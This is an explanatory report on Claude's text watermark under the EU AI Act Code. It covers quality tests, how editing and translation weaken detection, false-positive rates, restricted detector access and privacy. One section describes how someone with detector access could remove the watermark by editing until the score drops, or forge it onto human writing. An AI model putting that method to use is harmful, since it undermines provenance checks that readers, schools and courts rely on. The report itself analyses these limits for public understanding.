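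Anthropic cites both Google tests and says its internal testing found no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text. That result is what the theory predicts, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic has published no data from the testing and hasn't described how it measured creativity.

### Independent tests of prose and code

Nemecek and two colleagues at Case Western Reserve University tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text in September. They used its non-distortionary setting on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 open-ended questions, they generated one marked answer and two unmarked ones. Comparing the two unmarked answers showed how much the text changes when only the random numbers differ.

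They decided in advance how large a difference they would accept, and the prose stayed within those limits on both models:

- Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable another language model finds a text, was 0.3% lower with the watermark on both models. On Llama, it changed by 1.5% between the two unmarked answers, so new random numbers had a larger effect than the watermark.
- An AI judge that didn't know which answer was marked called most pairs a tie. Overall, the marked answers scored 50.1% on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama, where 50% means no preference.

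In this test, the watermark caused no more measurable change than running the same model again. The judge was a language model, though, and a skilled human reader might notice differences that it missed.

The results for code were less clear. The researchers had each model write ten programs with the watermark and ten without it for each of 364 programming problems. On Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked programs worked, compared with 61.4% of the unmarked ones. On Llama, 60.7% of the watermarked programs worked, compared with 63.8% of the unmarked ones. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that drop of 3.1 percentage points, and its range of uncertainty extended slightly beyond the five-point loss the researchers had set as their limit.

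A non-distortionary watermark shouldn't reduce the average number of working programs, so the Llama result may be due to an unlucky key. If the key favoured a mistake at some point in a problem, it could have favoured the same mistake in several of the ten programs. The researchers would have to repeat the test with many keys to find out.

Anthropic expects the watermark to have "a negligible effect" on the code Claude produces. Tests on open models partly support this, since between 25% and 31% of their programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. But the drop on Llama is a reason to test Claude's code rather than assume the effect is zero.

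### Why the results may not carry over to Claude

Nobody appears to have published an independent test of marked Claude models by early December 2026. Users can't switch the watermark off, and Anthropic hasn't released pairs of marked and unmarked answers. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could produce such pairs by changing one setting.

Comparing a new Claude model with an older one isn't a good way to measure the watermark's effect, since the models differ in many other ways. Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, thinks AI prose has become much worse since companies began to focus on code. A reader who found Fable 5.1's prose clumsier than Fable 5's couldn't tell whether the watermark or the training was responsible.

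The older models are better for comparison because Anthropic added the watermark to Opus 5 and several others months after their launch. Anyone who saved enough of these models' answers from August could ask the same questions again and compare the results, although Anthropic may have made other changes in the meantime.

Gruber doubts that Google's results apply to Claude because he considers Gemini a weaker writer. He argues by analogy that customers are less likely to notice a restaurant switching to instant coffee if its coffee was never good. He also wonders whether the watermark contributes to Gemini's weaker prose. Google's live test counts against this, because users rated Gemini no better without the watermark.

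His coffee comparison applies to some extent to the user ratings, but not to the mathematics, which doesn't depend on how good the model is. If Claude's next word is usually more predictable than Gemini's, the watermark also has fewer choices to influence. In the medical study, the stronger watermarks harmed small and specialised models most, while a large general-purpose model remained stable. Rieff and colleagues caution that commercial models are often much larger than any they tested and may behave differently.

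In its explanation of 14 August, Anthropic doesn't mention whether the watermark covers Claude's reasoning. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer. Rieff and colleagues tested watermarking this text in four open reasoning models, using red and green lists. At the strongest setting, Qwen-3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 77.1% when they marked both the reasoning and the answer, but only to 94.1% when they marked the answer alone. A non-distortionary watermark should do far less harm.

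### Speed and price

Anthropic says the watermark has a negligible effect on Claude's speed. Google measured a slowdown of about half a percent on Gemma 7B, which supports this. The percentage should be smaller for a larger model, because the model needs more computation for each token and the watermark doesn't.

Dathathri and colleagues also tested the faster of their two ways to combine the watermark with a small model that suggests tokens to the large one. The large model accepted about as many suggestions as without the watermark, so the watermark added little or no delay.

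The price per token hasn't changed, and Anthropic says the watermark produces no extra tokens. Outsiders can check this by counting the tokens on their bills, and Nemecek and colleagues report that the company's account has been accurate so far. A watermark could still raise a bill by making a model write more. In the reasoning experiment with red and green lists, the strongest setting lengthened the models' output by 36% to 69% when the watermark covered their reasoning, as they kept going back over points they had already settled. A non-distortionary watermark doesn't change the average length of an answer, for the same reason it doesn't change the average quality.

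## What a detected mark shows after editing, proofreading or translation

A detected watermark is evidence that Claude processed a text, but it doesn't show that Claude wrote it. Anthropic says the watermark can't distinguish a text Claude wrote from one it "heavily edited". Its help page adds that people often ask Claude to proofread, translate or summarise, so the ideas in a marked text may be someone else's, and that the text may have changed since Claude produced it. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* points out that a watermark isn't evidence of accuracy either.

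How strongly a text matches the key depends mainly on its length and on how many of its words Claude had a real choice about, so a translated essay should match much more strongly than a proofread one of similar length.

### Why a grammar fix leaves little trace

Early press reports didn't make this distinction. On 11 August, Southern (2026) warned in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* that marks could appear on human writing that Claude had edited. The next day, Axios listed proofreading, formatting and translation together as uses that might trigger a detection. Many users concluded that any text passed through Claude would be marked. In *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, Bergmann (2026) calls this fear misguided.

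Anthropic gave a more specific explanation on 14 August: "The watermark only applies to words Claude chooses." But Claude often returns a corrected essay by writing out the whole text again, token by token. Before Anthropic explained its method, United Nations University reasoned from this that a cleaned-up document could carry the mark even if every idea in it was human.

When a user asks Claude to correct only the grammar of an essay, the right next token is nearly always the next one in the user's text. Claude gives that token a probability close to 100%, so the watermarking key has almost no effect on which token is chosen. Only the corrections can carry the watermark, and Anthropic says there may be too few of them for it to be detected.

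The table applies the one-round example with "overcast" and "grey" to a text of 1,000 tokens. It treats some tokens as choices of that kind and the rest as certain. The numbers of choices are invented, and Claude's settings may differ.

| What Claude did | Real choices | Typical score, in standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the grammar | 30 | 0.2 |
| Polished every paragraph | 200 | 1.6 |
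| Translated the text | 350 | 2.7 |
| Wrote the text from a short prompt | 500 | 3.9 |

A detector with a cut-off of 2.5 would flag most of the texts Claude wrote and somewhat more than half of the translations. It would flag hardly more grammar-corrected essays than it would by chance.

The corrections might carry even less of the watermark than this if Claude's software counts every four-token context in the prompt as already used, as Desyatirikov's version of SynthID-Text does. In a proofread essay, the four tokens before a correction are usually copied from the user's text, so a one-token correction would usually have no watermark.

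### Why the score doesn't show how much Claude wrote

Holland & Hart told lawyers that a brief Claude drafted may carry the same type of signature as a lawyer's own brief that Claude only checked for grammar. The type is the same, but the signal is far weaker in the checked brief than in a drafted brief of the same length.

An edited text can still score high if it is long enough. In the example above, an essay of 6,000 tokens that Claude only polished would score about 3.8, almost the same as a 1,000-token essay that Claude wrote from scratch. If Claude only corrected grammar, at 30 corrections per 1,000 tokens, a text would reach 2.5 standard deviations after about 113,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. A detector could therefore flag the whole manuscript of an author like Lopp, who wrote his own book and had Claude edit it, even though no single chapter would stand out.

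Bergmann suggests that people may use the strength of the watermark to infer how much Claude contributed. A detector could help by reporting the average score per token, which doesn't automatically rise with length. In the example, the average is 0.562 for the text Claude wrote and 0.525 for the polished text. But an article written entirely by Claude could also average 0.525 if it had so many names, dates and fixed phrases that Claude had only 200 real choices per 1,000 tokens.

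The European Commission's Code allows companies to report what proportion of a text their AI produced, or where in the text the AI's changes are. Estimating that proportion from the watermark alone would have the same weakness, because the detector can't tell a person's words from words Claude had no choice about.

### Translations, code and quotations

Anthropic says that Claude's translations carry the watermark, since Claude chooses every word. But the original text limits those choices, because names, figures and technical terms usually have one correct equivalent. A free translation of an essay should therefore carry a stronger watermark signal than a translation of a contract.

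If Claude writes an article in English and a person translates it into French, the watermark doesn't carry over, because the translator chose the French words. A detector could therefore miss a French text whose content came entirely from Claude, even though it could flag a text that a person wrote and Claude translated into French.

The watermark may also be easier to detect in some languages than in others. Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations of watermarks in 11 languages, which found that both text quality and detectability varied. No company has published results by language for a watermark it uses.

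Results for code can be similarly misleading, since Anthropic expects most of the watermark in code to be in places like comments. A long comment by Claude may be enough for a detection even if a programmer wrote the function itself, while a function Claude wrote without comments may have no detectable watermark. Programs are also often short. In tests by Nemecek and colleagues, fewer than 1% of Gemma's code samples reached 200 tokens.

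A short quotation has too few words for a reliable result. A detector that needs four tokens of context can score only 26 tokens in a 30-token quotation. Even if the model had a real choice at all 26, like the one between "overcast" and "grey", the typical score would be only 1.3 standard deviations above chance.

Longer quotations can affect the result for a whole document. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* reports Anthropic's warning that quoted text may carry the watermark. If a reporter quotes 400 tokens of Claude's answer in a 2,000-token newspaper article, and all 400 were real choices, the quotation alone would score about 5. The whole article would score about 2.2, because the reporter's 1,600 tokens add chance variation and no signal.

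The detector could check the article in smaller pieces to find the quotation, but this raises the chance of wrongly flagging an unmarked article. If it splits the article into five passages and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked passages, an unmarked article has about a 5% chance of at least one wrong flag.

United Nations University notes that there may be no new text to watermark if Claude only adds headings or converts a file without rewriting the sentences. The converted file could still have a Content Credential that names Claude.

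### What ordinary editing does to the watermark

People often edit Claude's output, and each change can also affect the scores of unchanged tokens, because the detector calculates a token's score from that token and the ones just before it. With a four-token context, replacing one token spoils up to five scores, its own and those of the next four.

If an editor changes a share e of the tokens at random, a position keeps its original score only if all five tokens involved are unchanged. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the probability for a context of h tokens as

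(1 − e)^(h+1)

With four tokens of context, a position keeps its watermark signal only if its token and the four before it are unchanged. When the editor changes 10% of the tokens, about 59% of positions (0.9^5) keep the signal. At 20%, about 33% (0.8^5) do. The other positions score like unmarked text, which dilutes the average but doesn't count against the watermark.

The table shows the effect on a text that has 400 choices like the one between "overcast" and "grey" and starts at about 5 standard deviations above chance.

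| Tokens changed | Positions that keep their score | Typical score | Texts flagged at a cut-off of 2.5 | Tokens needed to return to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5.0 | more than 99% | 400 |
| 10% | 59% | 2.9 | about 67% | about 1,150 |
| 20% | 33% | 1.6 | about 19% | about 3,700 |

The last column rises quickly because a weaker signal still has to stand out from the same amount of chance variation. When only a third of the signal remains, the detector needs about nine times as much text.

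These figures depend on the length of the context, which Anthropic keeps secret. With two tokens of context, 73% of positions would keep their score after a 10% change. The figures also assume that changes are spread evenly, which is often untrue of real editing. An editor who replaces one 40-token paragraph also changes 10% of a 400-token text, but spoils only about 44 scores, so the typical result would be about 4.4 instead of 2.9. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely but that replacing every word will, which is consistent with both cases.

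Delbianco and colleagues tested short texts in a simulation with a one-round tournament. Their detector could report that the evidence supported a watermark, didn't support one, or was inconclusive. After random changes to 10% of the tokens, it recognised only 24% of marked texts of 200 tokens, and the results for about two-thirds were inconclusive. At 3,200 tokens, it recognised 90%. The simulated text was simpler than natural language, so the percentages don't apply directly to Claude.

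The same simulation showed that a detector tuned only on unedited output can fail on edited text. Delbianco and colleagues set one up to wrongly rule out a watermark in 10% of unedited marked texts. When they changed 15% of the tokens, it did so in 80% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the type of text. To avoid such errors, a detector would need to account for editing or return "inconclusive" more often.

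Under the Code, marks should withstand word substitution, paraphrasing and translation, but only as far as technically feasible. Theoretical work that Delbianco and colleagues cite suggests that no text watermark can withstand every capable attacker while the text keeps its quality.

### False positives in a pile of essays

Some words in unmarked text also match the key by chance. In an illustration from Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*, four of eight words match in an unmarked sentence, compared with seven of eight in a marked one. If each word has an even chance of matching, about one in 28 unmarked eight-word sentences would have seven or more matches. Longer texts and a higher cut-off make such results rarer but do not rule them out.

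Consider a university that checks 1,000 essays by people and 100 by Claude. At a false-positive rate of one in 100, the detector wrongly flags 10 of the human essays. If it also catches 80 of Claude's, it flags 90 essays in total, and one flag in nine is wrong. The proportion changes a great deal with the number of Claude essays and the cut-off:

| False-positive rate | Essays by people | Essays by Claude | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
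|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 80 | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 56% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 29 | 0.3% |

(The last row uses a stricter cut-off on the same essays and assumes that their scores vary as in the earlier examples. On average, 0.1 wrong flags means one in every ten such piles.)

A strict cut-off makes a flag much more trustworthy, but the university misses 71 of the 100 Claude essays instead of 20. The strict cut-off is usually still the better choice when a flag will be used to support an accusation of misconduct.

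The table also shows why a detector's score isn't the probability that Claude wrote the essay. The same score is much weaker evidence at a university where hardly anyone uses Claude. Anthropic says its key can be used to answer "What is the likelihood this was partly written by Claude?", but answering this also requires an estimate of how common Claude's text is among the documents checked. Delbianco and colleagues say that a detector's report must never present the score as "the probability that AI wrote this".

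Repeated checks raise each person's risk of being wrongly flagged. If a detector wrongly flagged one in 100 human-written texts, a student who handed in 20 essays of their own would have an 18% chance of at least one wrong flag. At one in 10,000, the chance would be 0.2%.

If a detector flags an essay that a student wrote and Claude polished, the result is a true positive, because Claude did process the text. A teacher who concludes from it that Claude wrote the essay is mistaken. Detector tests don't usually cover such mixed texts, because they compare fully marked text with unmarked text. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for human writing that a model has edited.

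Someone could also forge a watermark. United Nations University describes research presented in 2024 in which an ETH Zurich team added other watermarks to human-written text, with a success rate of over 80%, for less than $50. The team didn't test Claude's watermark, which didn't exist yet, but the result is a reason not to treat even a very high score as proof when someone had a motive to frame the writer.

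### No published error rate for Claude

Anthropic hasn't published a false-positive rate, a detection rate or a cut-off score for its detector. The Code doesn't set a number either, but it requires companies to demonstrate low error rates on their own marked output and on other content, and to test texts of different lengths and kinds. According to the Code's glossary, false positives can damage trust in a marking technique.

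The Code requires companies to watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, even though the result may be less reliable than for very long text. A text that must be watermarked can therefore still be too short for a useful check.

Tests by Nemecek and colleagues suggest how large that gap might be. They used unedited prose from two open models and set the false-positive rate to 1%. The detector caught 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. Given 1,000 human passages and 100 marked ones, all 200 tokens long, it would catch 39 of the marked passages and wrongly flag 10 of the human ones, so about one flag in five would be wrong. Claude's detector may do better, because the researchers used the simplest scoring method and Google's published software also includes a trained detector.

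Google's detector can return "uncertain" as well as "watermarked" or "unwatermarked", which suits short and edited texts better than a plain yes or no.

### When Claude's text has no reliable watermark

A text from Claude can lack a detectable watermark even if nobody has changed it. It may come from a model that Anthropic hadn't yet started marking, or it may be very short or highly predictable.

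Anthropic warns that the watermark may be unreliable on Sonnet 4.6 and five other older models if a developer changes temperature, top_p or top_k.

A lower temperature weakens the watermark because it makes the most likely token even more likely. If the model gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%, the winning token's score in a one-round tournament averages 0.58, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 94% and 6%, and the average drops to about 0.53. The detector would then need about eight times as much text for the same confidence. Setting top_k to 1 or the temperature to zero removes the signal completely.

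A higher temperature should instead give the key more choices to influence. But Anthropic's warning covers every non-default value, so part of the reason may be how its software handles these requests. The company hasn't explained the warning.

Claude app users can't change these settings, but a company that builds Claude into its own product may change them without telling its customers. Developers often set a low temperature for tasks that need consistent answers, such as sorting documents or extracting data. Two customers could therefore use the same older model through different products and get text with very different amounts of watermark.

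### How style-based detectors differ

Style-based detectors such as Pangram look for habits of AI writing. Anthropic's examples are the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and frequent use of the word "quietly". These detectors work on text from many models, including those without a watermark, and on text Claude wrote before September 2026. According to Axios, the publishing platform Substack has built Pangram's detection into its service.

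The accuracy of detectors such as Pangram depends on how much AI writing differs from human writing. OpenAI withdrew its own detector of this kind in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. Today's programs are newer, so that failure is weak evidence about Pangram's accuracy.

A style detector may repeatedly flag a person who naturally writes like an AI. False matches with a watermark key are mostly due to chance, so testing a second essay is a useful check. At a false-positive rate of one in 100, about one student in 10,000 would be wrongly flagged on both essays, unless the essays shared many phrases.

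Nemecek and colleagues cite 2023 research in which style-based detectors flagged non-native English writers unusually often. One explanation is that a smaller vocabulary makes writing more predictable, which shouldn't raise a watermark score.

Watermarking could still burden non-native writers more than others because they rely more on AI for help with their writing, a concern OpenAI raised in 2024. If Claude translated a researcher's paper from Portuguese, for example, a journal could wrongly treat the watermark as evidence that Claude wrote it.

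Using both kinds of detector can narrow down the explanations:

| Watermark detector | Style detector | Plausible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the text | Flags the text | Claude wrote or rewrote much of it |
| Flags the text | Doesn't flag it | Claude translated or edited it, a person reworked Claude's draft, or the match is chance |
| Doesn't flag it | Flags the text | another model or an unmarked Claude model wrote it, editing weakened the watermark, or a person writes in a similar style |
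| Doesn't flag it | Doesn't flag it | a person wrote it, or both detectors missed AI text |

### What schools, lawyers and press offices can infer

For a school, the value of a detected watermark depends on what it forbids. If students may not use AI at all, a strong match in a long essay is good evidence of a breach, provided the cut-off is strict. If they may use AI for proofreading or translation but not for drafting, the same match doesn't show whether a student broke the rules. The teacher would need to look at earlier drafts or the document's version history, or ask the student to explain the argument.

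Courts have similarly varied rules. Holland & Hart report that some US judges require lawyers to disclose any help from AI, while others require them to certify that they have checked AI-generated material. Still others rely on Rule 11, the existing federal rule on lawyers' responsibility for what they file. A detected watermark could prompt a judge to ask why a lawyer disclosed nothing, but it would not show whether the lawyer checked the citations. The firm expects watermarking to become "an audit tool, but not an authorship test".

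If a rule requires lawyers to disclose any use of AI, it also covers using Claude to correct a brief's grammar, even when the corrections are too few for a detector to find. Some lawyers may use Claude without realising it. Messias, the attorney whom Holland & Hart quote, notes that the legal AI products Harvey and Legora run on Claude, and that Anthropic applies the mark in the model, not in the legal app.

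Press offices that use Claude for light editing have less reason to worry than early reports suggested. The European Commission gives spelling and grammar correction as an example of the standard editing that the law exempts. A press release translated by Claude is more likely to trigger a detection, especially if it is long. A newspaper that checked both versions might find a watermark in the German translation but none in the English original. The press office could explain the result by sending the original and saying that Claude translated it.

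## Who can run the detector, and whether a mark can identify a user

A newspaper can check a press release for Claude's watermark only if Anthropic has given it access to the detector. In early December 2026, Anthropic offered access to certain kinds of organisation but not to the general public, so most people who use Claude can't test their own text. Anthropic says neither the watermark nor the key contains any information about who used Claude.

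### From no detector to a private preview

When Anthropic's plans became public, nobody outside the company could check a text for the mark. Southern reported on 11 August that Anthropic had not yet published its detection tools. On 13 August, *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (Stan, 2026) reported that neither the detector nor the algorithm had been published. On 14 August, Anthropic promised a detection API "soon" and said it was still working out the details.

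The limited access that began on 1 September was still a private preview in early December, when Anthropic listed these examples of eligible organisations:

- regulators
- law enforcement
- media
- fact-checkers
- independent researchers
- educational organisations
- civil society groups in the EU
- "select enterprises" that have to check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act

The last group seems to have become smaller. Shortly before 10 November, Anthropic was offering access to "enterprises" with that need, rather than "select" enterprises. It hasn't published how it chooses the enterprises.

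Organisations apply through the Claude Watermark Detector Access Request Form, which Anthropic links from its help page. Submitting the form registers interest but doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic plans to give more people access over time but gives no date.

Novelists, students and freelance translators don't fit any of these groups. A civil liberties group in the United States isn't on the list either, although Claude marks text there too. A school can apply, but Anthropic hasn't said whether an individual teacher can.

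### What the detector returns

Anthropic hasn't published a sample result. It wrote in August that someone with the key can "assign a probability" that Claude generated a text. The API might return a percentage, a score, or a yes or no. If it returned only a yes, an editor couldn't tell a 250-token text that barely passed the cut-off from a 5,000-token text that scored far above it.

The help page still promises technical guidance "as it becomes available". Organisations in the preview may already have instructions that Anthropic hasn't made public.

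The European Commission's Code doesn't require a detector to give a confidence score. Its results should be easy for ordinary people to understand and should identify the kind of mark found. The test is whether people understand the results, and there is no numerical threshold. The Code also encourages companies to show the public a simple result and give experts more detail. "Claude watermark found" could be enough to comply, though it would be little help in a dispute.

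### The Code's rules for detectors

A company can meet the Code's detection duty by publishing a specification that others can build from, releasing software, or running an online service. The table compares some of the rules with what Anthropic had made public about its text detector by early December.

| The Code's rule | Anthropic's text detector |
|---|---|
| Free of charge | no published price |
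| Open to the public if the public may see the content, with an exception for free-form text | open to eligible organisations |
| Any restriction under that exception must be temporary | plans for wider access, no date |
| A digitally signed copy of the result on request | no public description |
| Deletion of submitted text straight after the check | no published retention terms |
| A way to work with other companies' detectors by 2 February 2027 | no public description |

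Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use, but Anthropic is almost certainly too large to qualify. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups must always get unlimited free checks.

If a company replaces its detector, the new one must work at least as well and still recognise older marked content. A company that changed its watermarking key would therefore have to keep the old key to check earlier texts.

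The February deadline is meant to save people from trying every company's detector separately. Companies can agree on a standard way to send a text to several detectors, or run a shared detector. They can also put a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that points to the right detector. A signpost in Claude's text would show every reader which company's detector to use, defeating much of the purpose of restricting that detector.

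### Whether a private preview is enough

Some readers of the Code expected a public detector for text. In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (2026), written a month before the rules took effect, Goedecke thought AI companies would eventually have to offer free checks to every EU citizen. IPTC also describes a system that the public can use. Aaronson understood from Anthropic's announcement that anyone would be able to check for Claude's watermark.

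That is the Code's general rule, but the Code makes an exception for free-form text. A company may restrict a text watermark detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, to the extent that the detector is less reliable and could give misleading results. The law firm PLMJ also separates access to less reliable methods from the general duty to provide a free tool. Anthropic says its preview is consistent with its commitments under the Code, and its list of eligible organisations closely follows the Code's list of experts.

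A private preview can therefore comply, but Anthropic hasn't published enough to show that this one does. The exception depends on how unreliable the detector is, and Anthropic has published no error rates. If the detector were very reliable on long texts, Anthropic would have a weaker case for keeping the public from checking them. The Code also requires companies to ensure that eligible experts get access, and an application form doesn't show how many applicants Anthropic accepts or how long they wait.

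Documentation is a more immediate problem. Since Article 50(2) began to apply, companies that sign the Code have had to publish information on how to access their detectors and connect them to other software. Anthropic's public help page explains how to request access but has no technical instructions.

The exception applies to free-form text, such as an answer copied from a chat, so it may not cover every text Claude writes. A report that Claude saves as a PDF may count as "containerised text", which needs two marks, and the Code requires a way to detect each. The free file checker reads only the metadata, so on a strict reading of the Code, Anthropic should also let the public check the watermark in the PDF's words.

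Small companies that build products on Claude have a further problem, because they can be providers under the AI Act themselves. They may rely on Anthropic's watermark and detector instead of making their own, but they remain responsible for complying. Developers who use Google's Gemini models describe the same difficulty in the forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*. One runs a small game company in the EU, and another provides a WhatsApp assistant for restaurants in Spain. They cite Commission guidelines that let them rely on a model's built-in mark only if there is also a way to detect it. A similar company using Claude could send regulators and journalists to Anthropic's form, but the company might not get access to the detector.

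### What the public would gain from an open detector

Suppose a university with access to the preview flags a student's essay. The student wrote it but quoted a long passage from Claude, with a citation. If the student could run the detector, they could remove the quotation and check the essay again to see whether the quotation caused the result. They could also test several other essays to see whether the match was a fluke. But with a restricted detector, only the university can run these checks, and it may have already decided the case.

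The Code's signed results would help a little. Each must include a hash of the submitted text, the time of the check and an identifier for the detector. If the university gave the student the signed result, and the student had the exact version of the essay the university submitted, the student could calculate its hash and confirm that the university had checked that text and not an altered copy. The signature confirms what the detector returned, but the detector could still be wrong.

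The Code restricts text detectors because their results can mislead people. But an accused person most needs to challenge a result when it is unreliable. Universities could reduce this conflict by running any reasonable check a student asks for, and civil society groups with access to a detector could do the same for people outside universities.

A public detector would also produce more false accusations in total. In a hypothetical example, if people checked 10 million human-written texts a month and the detector wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would wrongly flag 1,000 texts a month. Many of the writers would have no teacher or editor to look at other evidence before someone posted the result online.

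### How an open detector helps people remove the watermark

With a detector, someone who wants to remove the watermark knows when to stop editing. In the earlier editing example, a marked text typically starts at 5 standard deviations above chance, and the detector flags texts at 2.5 or higher. (Claude's settings may differ.)

If a person with a detector replaces tokens at random and keeps checking, a typical text falls below the cut-off after they have changed about 13% of it. Someone without a detector has to guess how much to change, and would have to replace about half of the tokens to reduce the risk of a flag to 1%.

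An exact score reveals even more than a yes-or-no result. Someone could replace one word at a time and keep only the changes that lower the score. Keeping the changes that raise it could help a forger add the watermark to another person's writing. Stellman explains why AI companies tightly control both their detectors and their keys, and the Code recognises that uncontrolled access to a detector can weaken the watermark.

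An open detector could still limit the damage by showing the public only "found", "not found" or "uncertain" and allowing each person only a few checks a day. A student with one essay would hardly notice the daily limit, but it would slow a removal tool that needed hundreds of checks per text. People could get around the limit by opening more accounts. The Code encourages limits of this kind against malicious use, though they can't apply to the expert groups with unlimited access.

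Opening the detector to individual writers, with such limits, seems better than the current arrangement. A determined person can already avoid the watermark by using another model or paraphrasing the text, but someone falsely accused has no good substitute for running the detector.

### Google's detector is public for images but not for text

Aaronson wrote that Google heavily restricted who could detect its text watermark, and Google's own pages support his account. Mowshowitz, by contrast, wrote in August that Google had released a public detector more than two years earlier.

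Google launched its SynthID Detector in 2025, at first for early testers. In *SynthID Detector*, Google invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join a waiting list. An older web page, Google DeepMind's *SynthID*, said users could upload an image, a video, an audio file or a "text snippet", but Google DeepMind's *SynthID Detector onboarding form* mentions only images, audio and video. The form required applicants to be active journalists or verification professionals and to have a company email address.

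Google has since opened the detector to everyone, but only for images, video and audio, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. The detector also recognises files from partners such as OpenAI and NVIDIA. In the developer forum thread, a reply apparently from Google staff says that no public or self-service tool can check text from the Gemini models Google hosts. Google is working on text support for another detection service, with no release date.

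Mowshowitz may have been thinking of the image detector or of the SynthID-Text software that Google published for developers. That software includes a detector, but it works only for people who run their own model and hold their own key. It can't check Gemini's text without Google's key.

In the same thread, a developer asked whether text from the Gemini API carried a watermark. The first person to reply said it didn't, then later corrected this to say it did. Other developers asked for written confirmation because they couldn't check the text themselves. For text, Anthropic's preview is more open than anything Google has announced, because Anthropic has at least published who can apply.

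### What happens to text submitted for checking

People may want to check texts they have good reason to keep private, such as a leaked memo or an unpublished paper. Unlike Anthropic's file checker, a text detector can't safely run in the user's browser, because the browser would need the secret key and a skilled user could extract it. Users have to send the text to Anthropic's computers instead.

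The Code requires companies to treat submitted text as private and delete it immediately after the check, without keeping a word-for-word copy. They may keep limited records, such as traffic logs, for a short time to prevent abuse. They may process the text only to look for marks, with narrow exceptions such as security or feedback that the user has agreed to give.

Anthropic's help page gives no retention terms for the text detector. Organisations in the preview may have received them privately, and a newspaper should ask for them before submitting a confidential document. Even if Anthropic deletes the text at once, it could still have a log of when the newspaper ran the check.

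The Code also encourages companies to accept text in a scrambled form that hides its meaning. This would be difficult with a watermark like Claude's. A browser could replace every run of five tokens with a hash, but someone could recover the text because the runs overlap. After guessing the first four tokens, they could try every possible fifth token until the hash matched, then do the same for each token after that.

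### Why one shared key can't identify a user

Anthropic says no one could use the watermark or its key to recover information about a user, their organisation or their chats. Mowshowitz repeats this assurance to people worried about tracing.

The published method doesn't use names or account numbers to score words. Suppose two customers, Ana and Ben, each ask Claude for a weather report, and both answers reach the words "today was cold and". If Ana and Ben share a key, "overcast" gets the same score in both answers, and so does "grey".

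The detector would also give the same result for Ana's report no matter who submitted it. The words contain no second pattern that identifies Ana.

### How a different design could trace people

The worry about tracing mostly concerns what Anthropic could do later. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) includes an interactive example in which changing the key changes which words count as matches. A company could therefore give each customer a separate key, then trace a text by testing all the keys to see which one matches.

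Suppose a company has a million accounts, each with its own key. If each key has a false-positive rate of one in 100, about 10,000 innocent accounts would match any given text by chance. To keep the risk of even one wrong match at about one in 100, the company would need a false-positive rate of one in 100 million for each key. That requires a cut-off of about 5.6 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 when testing only one key.

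In the earlier one-round example, if half the tokens are real choices, a typical text reaches the lower cut-off at about 350 tokens and the higher one at about 2,100, or roughly 1,600 English words. Tracing an account would therefore take about six times as much text as detecting Claude, but a long article would be enough, so the critics are right that tracing is technically possible.

A company could also put a small amount of extra information in the watermark. One reader of Aaronson's blog suggested that regularly changing the key would let a detector estimate when Claude wrote a text, and wondered whether keys could reveal accounts that resell access to Claude in China. Aaronson replied that the watermark could at least identify the model that wrote the text, and perhaps carry a few more bits. Another reader, AlexT, predicted that user IDs "will happen eventually" if the watermark has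 room for them, whatever companies promise now.

A few bits in a watermark wouldn't be enough to identify a user. Five bits can distinguish 32 models, but distinguishing a million accounts takes about 20. If the mark encoded a date and a model name, those would still narrow the search for someone who also had Anthropic's usage records.

There is no published evidence that Claude's watermark carries any of this information, and adding user IDs would contradict Anthropic's statement. The Code doesn't require user IDs. Its privacy rules for signed metadata changed during drafting. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, complained that the second draft didn't address privacy in its main marking method and that existing data protection law wasn't enough. The final Code tells companies to leave sensitive information out of this metadata unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for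 it.

Even without a watermark, a company that still has the conversation in which Claude wrote a paragraph can search its records for those words and find the account. The Code allows companies to log their AI's output as an extra way of detecting it, but doesn't require this. Users must have some control over what the company stores and for how long. For someone who wants to keep their use of Claude private, how long Anthropic keeps their chats therefore matters more than the watermark.

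Researchers could partly test Anthropic's assurance without the key by sending the same carefully designed request from many accounts and measuring which words Claude prefers, much as Desyatirikov did when looking for the watermark. Claude's preferences should match across the accounts if they share a key and differ if they have separate keys. The test would be less likely to find an ID that affected only a few words in each answer.

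## Whether EU law requires marks this broad, and worldwide

EU law requires Anthropic to mark most of the prose that Claude writes for people in the EU. It doesn't require a mark on grammar corrections, translations or computer code, and it probably doesn't require one on text that never reaches the EU. Claude's watermark covers all of these, so Anthropic marks more than the law requires.

The rules come from three documents with different legal force. The AI Act is binding law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets Article 50, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act definitively. The Code is voluntary and has one section for providers and another for deployers. GeekWire reports that 82 of the Code's roughly 190 signatories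 signed the section on marking, Anthropic among them.

### Article 50(2), clause by clause

Article 50(2) applies to providers. A company counts as a provider if it offers a system in the EU under its own name, even for free and even if it had someone else develop the system. The Act binds providers wherever they are based, so it covers Anthropic, an American company.

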